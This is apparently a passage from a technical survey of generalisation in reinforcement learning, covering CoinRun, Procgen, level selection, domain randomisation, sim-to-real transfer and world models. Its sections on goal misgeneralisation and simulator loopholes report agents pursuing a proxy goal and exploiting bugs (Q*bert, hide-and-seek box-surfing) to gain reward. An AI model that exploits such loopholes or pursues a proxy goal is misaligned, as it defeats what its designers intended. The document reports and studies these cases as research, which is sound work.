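All four groups had perfect training scores, so those scores gave no clue about how well the agents would do elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the networks could memorise by removing the general rule about which objects were good. In each training maze, every object had a 50% chance of switching from a reward to a penalty or the reverse. The switches stayed the same whenever that maze came up again, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes still scored 2.0 in training. Those trained on 10,000 scored 1.2 in training and slightly below zero on unseen mazes.

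Testing with sticky actions, random starting positions or both did not reveal this memorisation, because agents that had overfitted to a few mazes still scored highly on those mazes. Unlike the Brute, these agents respond to what they see, so they can recover from a small disturbance and still use what they remember about a maze. Training with sticky actions didn't prevent the memorisation either.

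#### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to measure the generalization gap. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle is fatal. A seed determines the whole level, including its length and number of obstacles, and there are about 4 billion seeds.

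The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each on training sets of different sizes. One group of agents used DQN's network design, and the other used a deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | DQN's network: training | DQN's network: unseen | IMPALA's network: training | IMPALA's network: unseen |
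|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, the gap was about 33 percentage points for both networks. It fell below two points at 4,000 levels and below one at 8,000 with IMPALA's network, but was still nearly two points at 16,000 with DQN's. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends partly on its network.

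Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to improve agents trained on only 500 levels. Dropout, L2 regularisation and covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles all helped, but making the agent act more randomly during training helped most. This result differs from what Zhang and colleagues found with sticky actions, possibly because random actions take an agent further from its usual route than repeated actions do.

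In two other games, agents needed different numbers of training levels to perform as well on unseen levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, where several coins are scattered around a larger level, agents that trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 6,400 training levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4. In a maze game that shows the agent only a small area around itself, agents that trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of unseen ones. The gap disappeared when agents trained on 128,000 mazes.

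#### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, including a version of CoinRun. The set, called Procgen, became a standard test of generalisation. The researchers trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both.

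Larger networks learned faster, and in both CoinRun and Procgen they also did better on unseen levels, although many people would expect them to memorise more and generalise less. DQN's network almost completely failed to learn.

### Why a memorised route stops paying

If an agent trains on 100 equally likely CoinRun levels, memorising a route through one level it used to fail raises its average success rate by one percentage point. With 10,000 levels, the same route adds only 0.01 percentage points. But learning to jump when a pit comes close helps on every level with pits, however many levels there are.

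An agent with fewer levels also gets more practice at each. In the CoinRun experiment, agents with unlimited levels played about 2 million different ones, spending roughly 128 steps on each. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels would play each about 125 times. With unlimited levels, almost none comes up twice, so memorising a route doesn't help.

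More levels can improve an agent's score on the levels it trains on. In CoinRun-Platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, as memorising became harder, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the agent learns skills on easy levels that it can use on harder ones, and that a larger set contains more levels at each stage of difficulty.

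The order of levels matters too. In another Procgen experiment, every episode began on the same first level, continued to the same second level if the agent succeeded, and ended when it failed, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents learned to get through the first several levels and seemed to be making good progress. But when the researchers put levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

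Training on a few levels can still be useful if they are the right ones. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, trained agents on at most two levels of each game. In a game based on Zelda, the player has to find a key and take it to a door while avoiding three types of enemy that move at different speeds. An agent trained on the first two levels, which together contain all three types, never won. Only training on the first and fourth levels, which share one type of enemy and contain just two types between them, led to consistent wins. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), which also used a version of Zelda, agents trained on a single level often did worse on new levels than random play.

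### Choosing levels as well as sampling them

A generator that produces levels at random will make many that are too easy to teach the agent anything, and possibly some that no one could complete. A program can instead choose levels according to how the agent is doing. One way to choose them is by regret:

regret(π, c) = best possible return in level c − return of π in level c

The table shows three example levels in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a coin and 0 for failing, so its average return is its success rate. The last column gives another measure, learnability, which is explained below.

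| Level | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one small pit | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: several pits and monsters | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C: coin sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that picks the level with the lowest score will choose C, where there is nothing to learn, while one that picks the level with the highest regret will choose B, where the agent has the most room to improve.

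In practice, no one knows the best possible return in a newly generated level. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates it with a second agent:

1. A designer network builds a level.
2. The main agent and a second agent both play it.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's return minus the main agent's.
4. The designer and the second agent learn to increase this difference, while the main agent learns to reduce it.

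If the second agent succeeds on level B 70% of the time, the estimated regret is 0.3. The designer gains nothing from building level C, because both agents fail there. It gains the most from levels that one agent can solve and the other can't yet. But if both agents succeed on B 40% of the time, the estimate is zero, even though the true regret is 0.6.

In theory, PAIRED guarantees that the main agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret over all the levels the designer can build. This holds only if training reaches a point where none of the three networks can do better by changing alone, which may never happen.

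#### Replaying useful levels

Prioritized Level Replay, which Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced around the same time, samples levels from an ordinary generator, without a designer network or a second agent. It scores each level by the errors in the agent's value estimates while playing it. Large errors suggest that the agent can still learn from that level. The program then replays high-scoring levels more often, along with some it hasn't tried recently. This resembles the prioritised replay buffer described earlier, but the program stores levels instead of old transitions, so the agent generates fresh data with its current policy each time it replays one.

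In *No Regrets* (2024), Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues examined the scores that such methods used to approximate regret. They found that these scores mostly reflected how often the agent succeeded, and that agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They proposed selecting levels by learnability instead:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The program generates many random levels, lets the agent play each several times to estimate p, and trains mostly on those with the highest values.

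Regret and learnability rank a level differently when it is possible but far beyond the agent's current ability. Replacing the wall in level C with a long series of difficult jumps would raise its regret from 0 to 1, but its learnability would stay at 0 until the agent succeeded at least once. Choosing levels by learnability avoids wasting time on ones that are currently hopeless, but it would also exclude a level that the agent could learn only through deliberate exploration.

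*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes a program that trains in a few contexts, then estimates how well an agent trained in each remaining context would do there and how much worse it would do elsewhere. The program next trains in the context with the largest estimated improvement in performance across the whole family.

All these methods change how often the agent trains on each kind of level. An agent that trains mostly on unusually hard levels may do worse on the ones the generator usually produces, so researchers need to decide which levels matter before they compare methods.

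### XLand, AdA and Kinetix

The largest projects vary the aim of the game as well as its layout. In 2021, DeepMind described XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the goals. One game might require the agent to put a yellow ball near a purple pyramid, and another to hide from an opponent. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 200 billion steps. The program selected games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The finished agents made some progress on nearly all the unseen test games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

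AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, learned in a larger version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. It gets several attempts at each task. Its weights don't change during these attempts, so it adapts by using its memory of earlier ones. In many unseen tasks, it adapted within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did. This form of training suits families of tasks that look identical but need different solutions, because an agent that finds nothing behind the left door can try the right door on its next attempt.

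These projects needed computing resources that few other groups have. Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, is a two-dimensional alternative that runs on GPUs. A program assembles random shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The same rule covers tasks as different as walking, throwing and balancing. After training on tens of millions of random tasks, an agent could solve some human-designed tasks that it had never practised. With some practice, it also solved tasks that agents trained from scratch could not.

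Random tasks in Kinetix are built from the same basic parts as the hand-designed ones, so its results show transfer to new arrangements of familiar parts, not to a different kind of physics. The same applies to XLand. Video models that generate playable scenes may eventually offer a wider range, though their scenes may also be less accurate.

### When the coin is always at the end

In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent that heads for the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end, and adding more such levels does not favour either behaviour.

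In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether PPO agents had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. They trained agents on ordinary levels, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but they usually ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. They distinguish this from capability failures, such as getting stuck or walking into an obstacle. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal than an incompetent one can by accident.

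*CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares its name with the game, gives figures for a similar experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected 59.13% of the moved coins, compared with 55.50% for an agent that only moved and jumped to the right, without using the screen as input. The trained agent was better at staying alive, which could explain the whole difference.

That experiment used at least six times as many training levels as the original CoinRun study needed to close the generalisation gap. Measuring this gap could not reveal the problem, because unseen levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end.

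#### Moving a few coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Randomizing its position in 2% of levels made agents go for the coin far more often in the test, and doing so in more levels increased the effect.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in reward. If an agent that heads for the end collects 59% of moved coins, it misses 41%. When only 2% of levels have a moved coin, this costs it:

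0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008

or less than 1% of its average return. That was enough to change what the agents learned, presumably because the coin is easy to see and the skills needed to reach it are the same.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to collect coins wherever they were in a level, even though the coins' positions in training varied only within the rightmost 20% of each level.

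In a less encouraging maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner still took the agent close to the cheese, while a coin placed anywhere in a CoinRun level could be far from the end.

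#### Other cues that training leaves ambiguous

Varying a goal's position during training can still leave unclear which of its other features the agent should follow. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned to follow colour rather than shape, and nothing in its training had indicated which mattered.

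A cue can also be useful in training without being a perfect substitute for the goal. In one game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening one used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

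Even within one agent, different parts of the network can learn different cues. PPO trains a policy to choose actions and a second output, the critic, to estimate the return. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to screens near the wall at the end of a level, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The policy had learned to go right, even past the position the critic had learned to value.

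#### Which variations to include

Kirk and colleagues argue against relying only on random generation, because researchers can't tell from the seeds what has changed between two levels. They recommend combining it with features that researchers can control separately, such as the position or colour of the goal. Researchers can then test suspected shortcuts one at a time, but only those they have already thought of.

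Choosing levels by regret may help when few levels reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. An agent that always goes to the end loses less than 1% of its average return if 2% of coins have moved, but its regret is at its maximum on a level where it misses the coin. A program that looks for high regret should therefore return to that level much more often than random sampling would. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that comes close to minimising worst-case regret avoids this kind of failure, while one that comes close to maximising average return may not. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than random sampling, although it didn't always find a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret. Regret-based training also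 needs a generator that can move the coin, because an agent that ignores coins has no regret on levels where the coin is at the end.

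## When the simulator differs from the world it stands for

A level generator can vary only what its programmers built into it, so an agent that succeeds on every generated level may still fail in the physical world, where a robot has to work.

A simulator can be wrong in three ways. Its physics or images may be inaccurate, for example because a simulated floor has more grip than the real one. Its timing may be unrealistic, usually because the simulated world stops while the agent chooses an action. It may also contain loopholes that let the agent earn reward in the program but don't exist in the real task, such as a bug that lets an object slide through a wall. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the sim-to-real gap.

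### A game that does not wait

In ALE, as in most benchmarks, the game pauses until the agent submits an action, which then takes effect immediately. Carmack's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* compare this to a board game. The real world keeps moving while the agent computes, and even an agent fast enough to keep up acts on old information because cameras, cables and motors add delays.

Suppose the ball in Breakout moves two pixels per frame and an action takes ten frames to have an effect. The ball will have moved 20 pixels by the time the paddle responds. The agent can learn to aim ahead, but the screen no longer shows everything it needs to know. If it makes a decision every four frames, its last two or three actions haven't taken effect when it chooses the next one, so those pending actions are now part of the state. With 18 possible actions, even two pending ones can combine in 324 ways, and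 the best move for the same screen may differ depending on which are pending. One remedy is to give the network its recent actions as an input, but Carmack notes that most Atari agents don't receive even their latest one.

According to Carmack, most older methods that learn values or policies directly still work fairly well with added delay, although their scores drop quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. He reports that many newer, high-scoring agents fail completely, because they learn by predicting the effect of each action and treat that effect as immediate. Programming the right delay into those predictions would recover much of the loss, but he regards this as avoiding the problem. He gives no scores for these comparisons in his notes.

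### Physical Atari

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), including Carmack, describe in *Physical Atari* a robot that introduces these problems into familiar games. Three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. The joystick connects to a small computer that runs ALE at 60 frames a second, and a camera films the computer's five-inch screen. The agent sees only the camera's pictures. It must also get its reward from them, by reading square markers beside the game that stand for 1, −1 or 0. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

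To measure the delay, the researchers displayed a marker that told the robot where to move the joystick, then timed how long the joystick's signal took to arrive. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, close to a person's reaction time:

0.165 seconds × 60 frames per second ≈ 10 frames ≈ 2.5 decisions of four frames each

The full delay is longer because this figure excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action. Some movements took only about 125 milliseconds, so a single fixed correction would not suit every movement.

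The agent is a variant of DQN adapted for real-time play. It sends each action before its next learning update, to keep the delay as short as possible. Its network also receives a running average of its recent actions. It practised six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) for five and a half hours each, about three times as long as Atari 100k allows. The researchers ran this four or five times per game, about 145 hours in total, and never had to intervene.

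The agent improved on all six games, with similar results from run to run, but it was still far from mastering some of them. In Pong, its average reward since the start of training remained below zero, so it had lost more points than it had won. Javed and colleagues report reward per step instead of game scores, which makes the results hard to compare with those from ordinary ALE.

#### A second robot of the same design

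In another experiment, agents trained for six hours on each of the six games. The researchers then tested each policy on the robot and joystick it had been trained on and on a second set built to the same design. The policies did worse on the second set in all six games, especially those that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but consistently missed it narrowly. The paper shows the losses only in a chart, and it doesn't separate the effect of the robot from that of the joystick.

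The researchers also let agents keep learning after the switch in Pong and Kangaroo, with two or three runs on the new robot for each game. Performance dropped at first, then improved with practice. The policies had therefore learned something about the original robot that was wrong for the new one, but the agents could correct it.

### Breakout through a camera

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained in simulation, which Javed and colleagues did not do. Its system is simpler than theirs and costs under $400, excluding the computers. It sends keystrokes electronically instead of moving a joystick, and each keystroke lasts 116 milliseconds to match an average human key press.

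They trained one DQN agent on Breakout for 10 million steps in each of three set-ups. The first was an ordinary simulator. The second replaced the simulator's images with pictures from a camera pointed at the screen, but the game still paused for each decision. In the third, the game ran on a separate computer at normal speed, and the agent had to see it through the camera and act through keystrokes. The table gives interquartile means over 100 test games. The last column converts them into Breakout points, using the usual reference scores of 1.7 and 30.5.

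| Trained in | Tested in | Human-normalised score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simulator | 11.61 | 336 |
| Simulator | Camera, game pauses | 0.01 | 2 |
| Simulator | Camera and keystrokes, real time | 0.02 | 2 |
| Camera, game pauses | Same | 0.65 | 20 |
| Camera, game pauses | Same, picture shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 | 2 |
| Camera and keystrokes, real time | Same | 0.49 | 16 |
| Camera and keystrokes, real time | Same, picture shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 | 2 |

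The simulator-trained agent fell from 11 times the human level to almost random play. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 1,160%, which is the drop in the normalised score multiplied by 100. The agent lost 99.8% of its original advantage over random play.

In the second row, the agent failed as soon as it had to use the camera, even though the game still paused for it, so timing was not the main reason. The camera's pictures were slightly darker, blurred and distorted, which would hardly trouble a person. The failure resembles that of the agents confused by a red Breakout paddle, whose training had also never varied the image.

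Training on the real system helped, but not very much. The real-time agent took 19.1 days to complete 10 million steps, compared with 0.3 days in simulation, and still scored only half as much as a person. Moving the cropped area of the picture up by five pixels made the agent useless. Training on a real device therefore does not make a policy robust if the device always presents the same view.

These results come from one game and one agent per set-up, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.49 could be due to chance. The camera also lowered the score surprisingly far, even for an agent that trained with it. Perhaps some pictures showed the screen before it had finished changing, which would have added a delay to a set-up meant to have none.

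### Training in many slightly wrong simulators

Zhou and colleagues trained their agent on a single, clean version of Breakout. The usual way to prepare a policy for the real world is domain randomisation, in which a program changes the simulator's physics or images from one episode to the next. The real world is still a context the agent has never seen, as the previous section put it, but it only has to resemble some of the versions the agent has practised in.

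Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used this method to teach a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block. The task was to rotate the block to a given orientation, then to another, and so on until the hand dropped it. The simulator could not fully reproduce the real hand, which has tendons and soft contact surfaces. At the start of each episode, a program therefore multiplied its physical settings by random factors, including:

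- between 0.95 and 1.05 for the size of the block;
- between 0.7 and 1.3 for friction;
- between 0.5 and 1.5 for the masses of the block and the parts of the hand;
- between 0.3 and 3 for damping in the joints.

The program also delayed actions, pushed the block with small random forces and sometimes froze the reported positions of the fingertip tracking markers, as happens when a real camera loses sight of a marker. A separate network learned to locate the block in camera images by training on pictures with random lighting, textures and camera positions. The researchers did not give the policy readings from the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate the sensors' noise realistically.

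With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn, compared with about three without it. A cluster of 384 machines produced two simulated years an hour, so 100 years took about 50 hours. On the real hand, the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 goals in a row, and the one trained without it a median of zero.

The policy network had memory, which let it adapt during an episode. The settings stayed fixed throughout each episode, so the first few movements could reveal, for example, how heavy the block was.

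#### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone has to choose these ranges, and wide ones can make the task too hard for a policy that can't yet do anything. A follow-up paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), introduced automatic domain randomisation, which generates a growing range of steadily harder simulations. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. The researchers also made the simulator more accurate by adding tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusting them until their movements matched recordings from the real hand, which improved performance significantly.

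*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives a rule of this kind for walking robots. Every randomisation range is multiplied by a coefficient that starts at 0. The coefficient rises by 0.01 if the robot completes an episode without falling and stays close enough to the commanded speed. Otherwise, it drops by 0.01. Reaching the full ranges therefore takes at least 100 successful episodes.

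#### Legged and humanoid robots

Training that took days in 2018 can now take minutes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two commercial humanoid robots on a single graphics card, using thousands of simulated copies. The program randomised the robots' masses, friction, the strength of the motor controllers and the delay before each action. It also put the robots on rough ground and pushed them every few seconds. With four larger cards, the researchers trained a policy that let a real robot dance for more than two minutes.

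Speed matters because the first policy often fails. Engineers try it on the robot, find where the simulator differs from reality, change the simulator and train again. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that its humanoid walked well in simulation but often stumbled in reality, because its ankles were too stiff to adjust when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team then added random bumps to the simulated ground, starting halfway through training so that the policy could first learn to move in the intended style.

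Several projects randomise timing as well as physics. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the minimum delay from two simulation steps to five while training a humanoid on several gaits. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) used sticky actions, a technique from Atari, repeating the previous action 10% of the time to allow for timing errors on a real robot hand.

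These papers show that transfer from simulation can work without any practice on the real robot. They provide less evidence of how often it works, because developers usually describe the policies they deployed and not all the ones they discarded.

### The price of preparing for many worlds

A policy that has to work in many simulated worlds may be too cautious in the real one. Suppose a robot trains on two kinds of floor, each half the time, and can't tell them apart by sight. Walking fast earns 10 on a floor with good grip, but on a slippery floor the robot falls and earns 0. Walking slowly earns 6 on both.

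| Policy | Good grip | Slippery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Test the floor, then choose | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Without a memory, the robot learns to walk slowly. If every real floor has good grip, it loses 4 of a possible 10 points by guarding against slippery floors it will never walk on. A policy with a memory can take a few careful steps first, losing 1 point in this example, and then choose the right speed for the floor.

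Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared narrow, wide and carefully tuned ranges for a full-sized humanoid. The robot followed a commanded speed least accurately with narrow ranges, with an average error of 0.345 metres per second, compared with 0.265 for wide ranges and 0.201 for tuned ones.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure the robot as accurately as they can, then randomise only what remains uncertain. But measurement takes time, and some projects skip part of it. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varied the properties of a humanoid's joints by 50% in either direction to avoid having to model the motors beforehand.

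#### Errors that no setting can produce

Wider ranges don't help if the simulator's equations leave something out. Cha and colleagues show why by treating each change of settings as an error in the force at a joint. In a simplified version, a joint moves a mass m with acceleration a when the motor applies a force F, so that m × a = F. If the real mass is 20% larger, then:

1.2 × m × a = F, which means m × a = F − 0.2 × m × a

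A robot 20% heavier than the original behaves like the original with an extra force of −0.2 × m × a, where m is the original mass and a is the acceleration. Randomising the mass therefore only produces force errors proportional to the acceleration. A worn gear that sticks in certain positions causes errors that depend on position, which no choice of mass can imitate.

They instead generate the errors with a small neural network, which takes the robot's current state and outputs an extra force for each joint. The network gets new random weights at the start of every episode, so the policy can't learn to compensate for one pattern of errors. In tests on a 100-kilogram humanoid, both simulated and real, this made policies more robust than ordinary randomisation did. Someone still has to choose a limit on the size of the extra forces, so the method doesn't remove the trade-off between robustness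 and caution.

### Loopholes in the program

An agent can also do well in a simulator because of the simulator's mistakes. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that score well. One of their agents found a bug in Q*bert. After finishing the first level, it hopped around in a way that looked random. The next level did not start, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed towards a million.

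In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar discoveries in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with ramps and movable boxes. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the program let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The seekers also learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. The hiders learned to force ramps out of the playing area.

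Training could not identify these agents' exploits as mistakes, because the reward came from the program, which rewarded them just as it did ordinary play. An agent learns to maximise reward in the program it is given, even when that means using parts of it in ways the programmers did not intend. Errors in a learned simulator can create similar opportunities for exploits, as can a faulty grader in a software task.

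Whether an exploit is a problem depends on what the program stands for. If the aim is the highest possible score in a particular copy of Q*bert, the bug is a legitimate discovery, and Vandergrift and colleagues would call exploiting it solving the simulator. Riding a box in hide-and-seek is a problem if the program represents people or robots in a real room, because the policy would fail there immediately.

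Domain randomisation removes some loopholes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives this as one reason for varying a robot's simulated physics, since a trick that needs an exact friction value stops working when friction changes every episode. But if a simulator's rules let agents push themselves along in mid-air, they can do so at any friction level, so randomising friction would not discourage it. Programmers have to notice an exploit like that and fix the rule. Training partly on the real machine would also expose it, because the trick would get no reward there.

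### Learning in simulation or on the machine

Javed and colleagues conclude that robots need to keep adapting on the device itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. Policies learned on one robot did worse on another of the same design.
2. A simulator can differ from a robot more than two such robots differ from each other.
3. Policies trained in simulation can therefore lose even more when they move to a robot.
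4. Learning on the robot removes the difference, and further learning repaired the damage in the two games tested.

Step 3 is the weak point. The policies in step 1 had practised on a single robot, so their training didn't prepare them for a slightly different one. In simulation, domain randomisation can train a policy on thousands of slightly different robots to prepare it for such differences. The same experiment could even be evidence against learning on the device, because it produced policies that suited only one machine. A company with a thousand robots would have to let each one practise separately or find a way to combine what they learned. The evidence for step 4 is stronger, although it covers only two games and a few runs.

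*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Physical Atari*, describes a small four-legged robot and a matching simulator. Trained directly on the robot, two very different algorithms produced competent walking in about an hour, in five trials each. With the simpler algorithm, the robot reached 2 to 4 centimetres per second.

They also trained 2,304 policies in the simulator without any domain randomisation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. Training them all on one robot would have taken more than three years. They picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second and tested them on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulator was accurate enough for basic transfer. But the fastest policy in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the robot, so the simulator was a poor guide to which policy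 was best.

The simulator also contributed to the learning on the robot. Lupu and colleagues chose the settings for the simpler algorithm by comparing 100 combinations in simulation, with ten runs of each. At 80 minutes a run, the length of their trials on the robot, those 1,000 runs would have taken about 56 days of continuous walking. Learning on the robot took an hour partly because they searched for suitable settings in simulation.

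There is a strong case for training walking robots in simulation first, because early attempts can break a machine and a simulator lets engineers correct a mistake and retrain within minutes. But simulation can't supply the particular wear, delay and calibration of one robot, and a few hours of learning on that robot may be the easiest way to find out about them. Training in simulation and then on the real robot works well, although the policy must avoid damaging the robot while exploring.

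For Atari, no one seems to have made the comparison that would settle the matter, between policies trained in simulation and policies trained on the robot from the start. Javed and colleagues suggest training policies in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames and then testing them on the physical system. A fair comparison would vary the delay and the camera image during that training, because Zhou and colleagues have shown how badly an agent can do without such variation. It would also give the simulator-trained policies as much practice on the robot as the policies trained there from the start.

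## Simulators learned from data

For many tasks, no one has written a simulator, and the agent has only the real task and a record of what happened there. The agent can use that record to learn a simulator, called a world model. A world model is usually a neural network that takes recent observations and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.

A world model gives the learner more access than the real task does. Even when the task allows only online access, the learner can start the model from any recorded screen and try any action, any number of times. However, a world model is less reliable than an emulator. Reloading a saved Atari game restores exactly the same game, whereas a world model's prediction for an unfamiliar screen may be wrong, and the output doesn't indicate how accurate it is.

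### Planning, practising and generating worlds

AlphaZero searches ahead using the exact rules of chess or Go. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules with a learned world model. Its program, MuZero, turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, the model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. It also estimates from each hidden state which actions are promising and what return to expect.

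MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and action choices, not screens, so its hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect them, such as the colour of the background. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, extending the search from the 0.1 seconds per move used in training to as much as ten seconds helped MuZero as much as it helped AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. In Atari, the gains from longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulated continuations per decision, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model was less accurate.

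Other agents, such as SimPLe and the Dreamer series, train their policies on imagined episodes, which are played inside a world model. When the policy plays the real game, it chooses actions without searching.

DeepMind's Genie series uses world models to generate playable worlds. The first Genie, from 2024, learned from internet videos of platform games and could turn a single picture into a simple game. Genie 3, from 2025, generates three-dimensional scenes from a written description that a person can move through in real time for a few minutes.

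### One cycle of learning

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, introduced SimPLe along with the two-hour test now called Atari 100k. SimPLe repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, or about seven minutes, and stores the screens, actions and rewards. The first time, it plays at random.
2. The program trains the world model on everything stored so far. The model takes four screens and an action, and predicts the next screen and the reward. The recordings contain the right answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
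3. The program picks a random moment from the recordings, and the policy plays on from there inside the model. Each predicted screen becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The episode usually stops after 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of play.
4. PPO updates the policy using these imagined episodes. Because they are so short, the program adds an estimate of the later return to the final reward.
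5. The updated policy returns to the real game to collect another 6,400 steps.

After 15 rounds, SimPLe has played 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones, about 148 for each real step. At normal speed, the imagined play would last nearly 12 days.

The agent has to keep returning to the real game because the first model has trained only on random play. In Breakout, random play probably never gets the ball behind the wall, so the model can't learn what happens there until a better policy does so in the real game.

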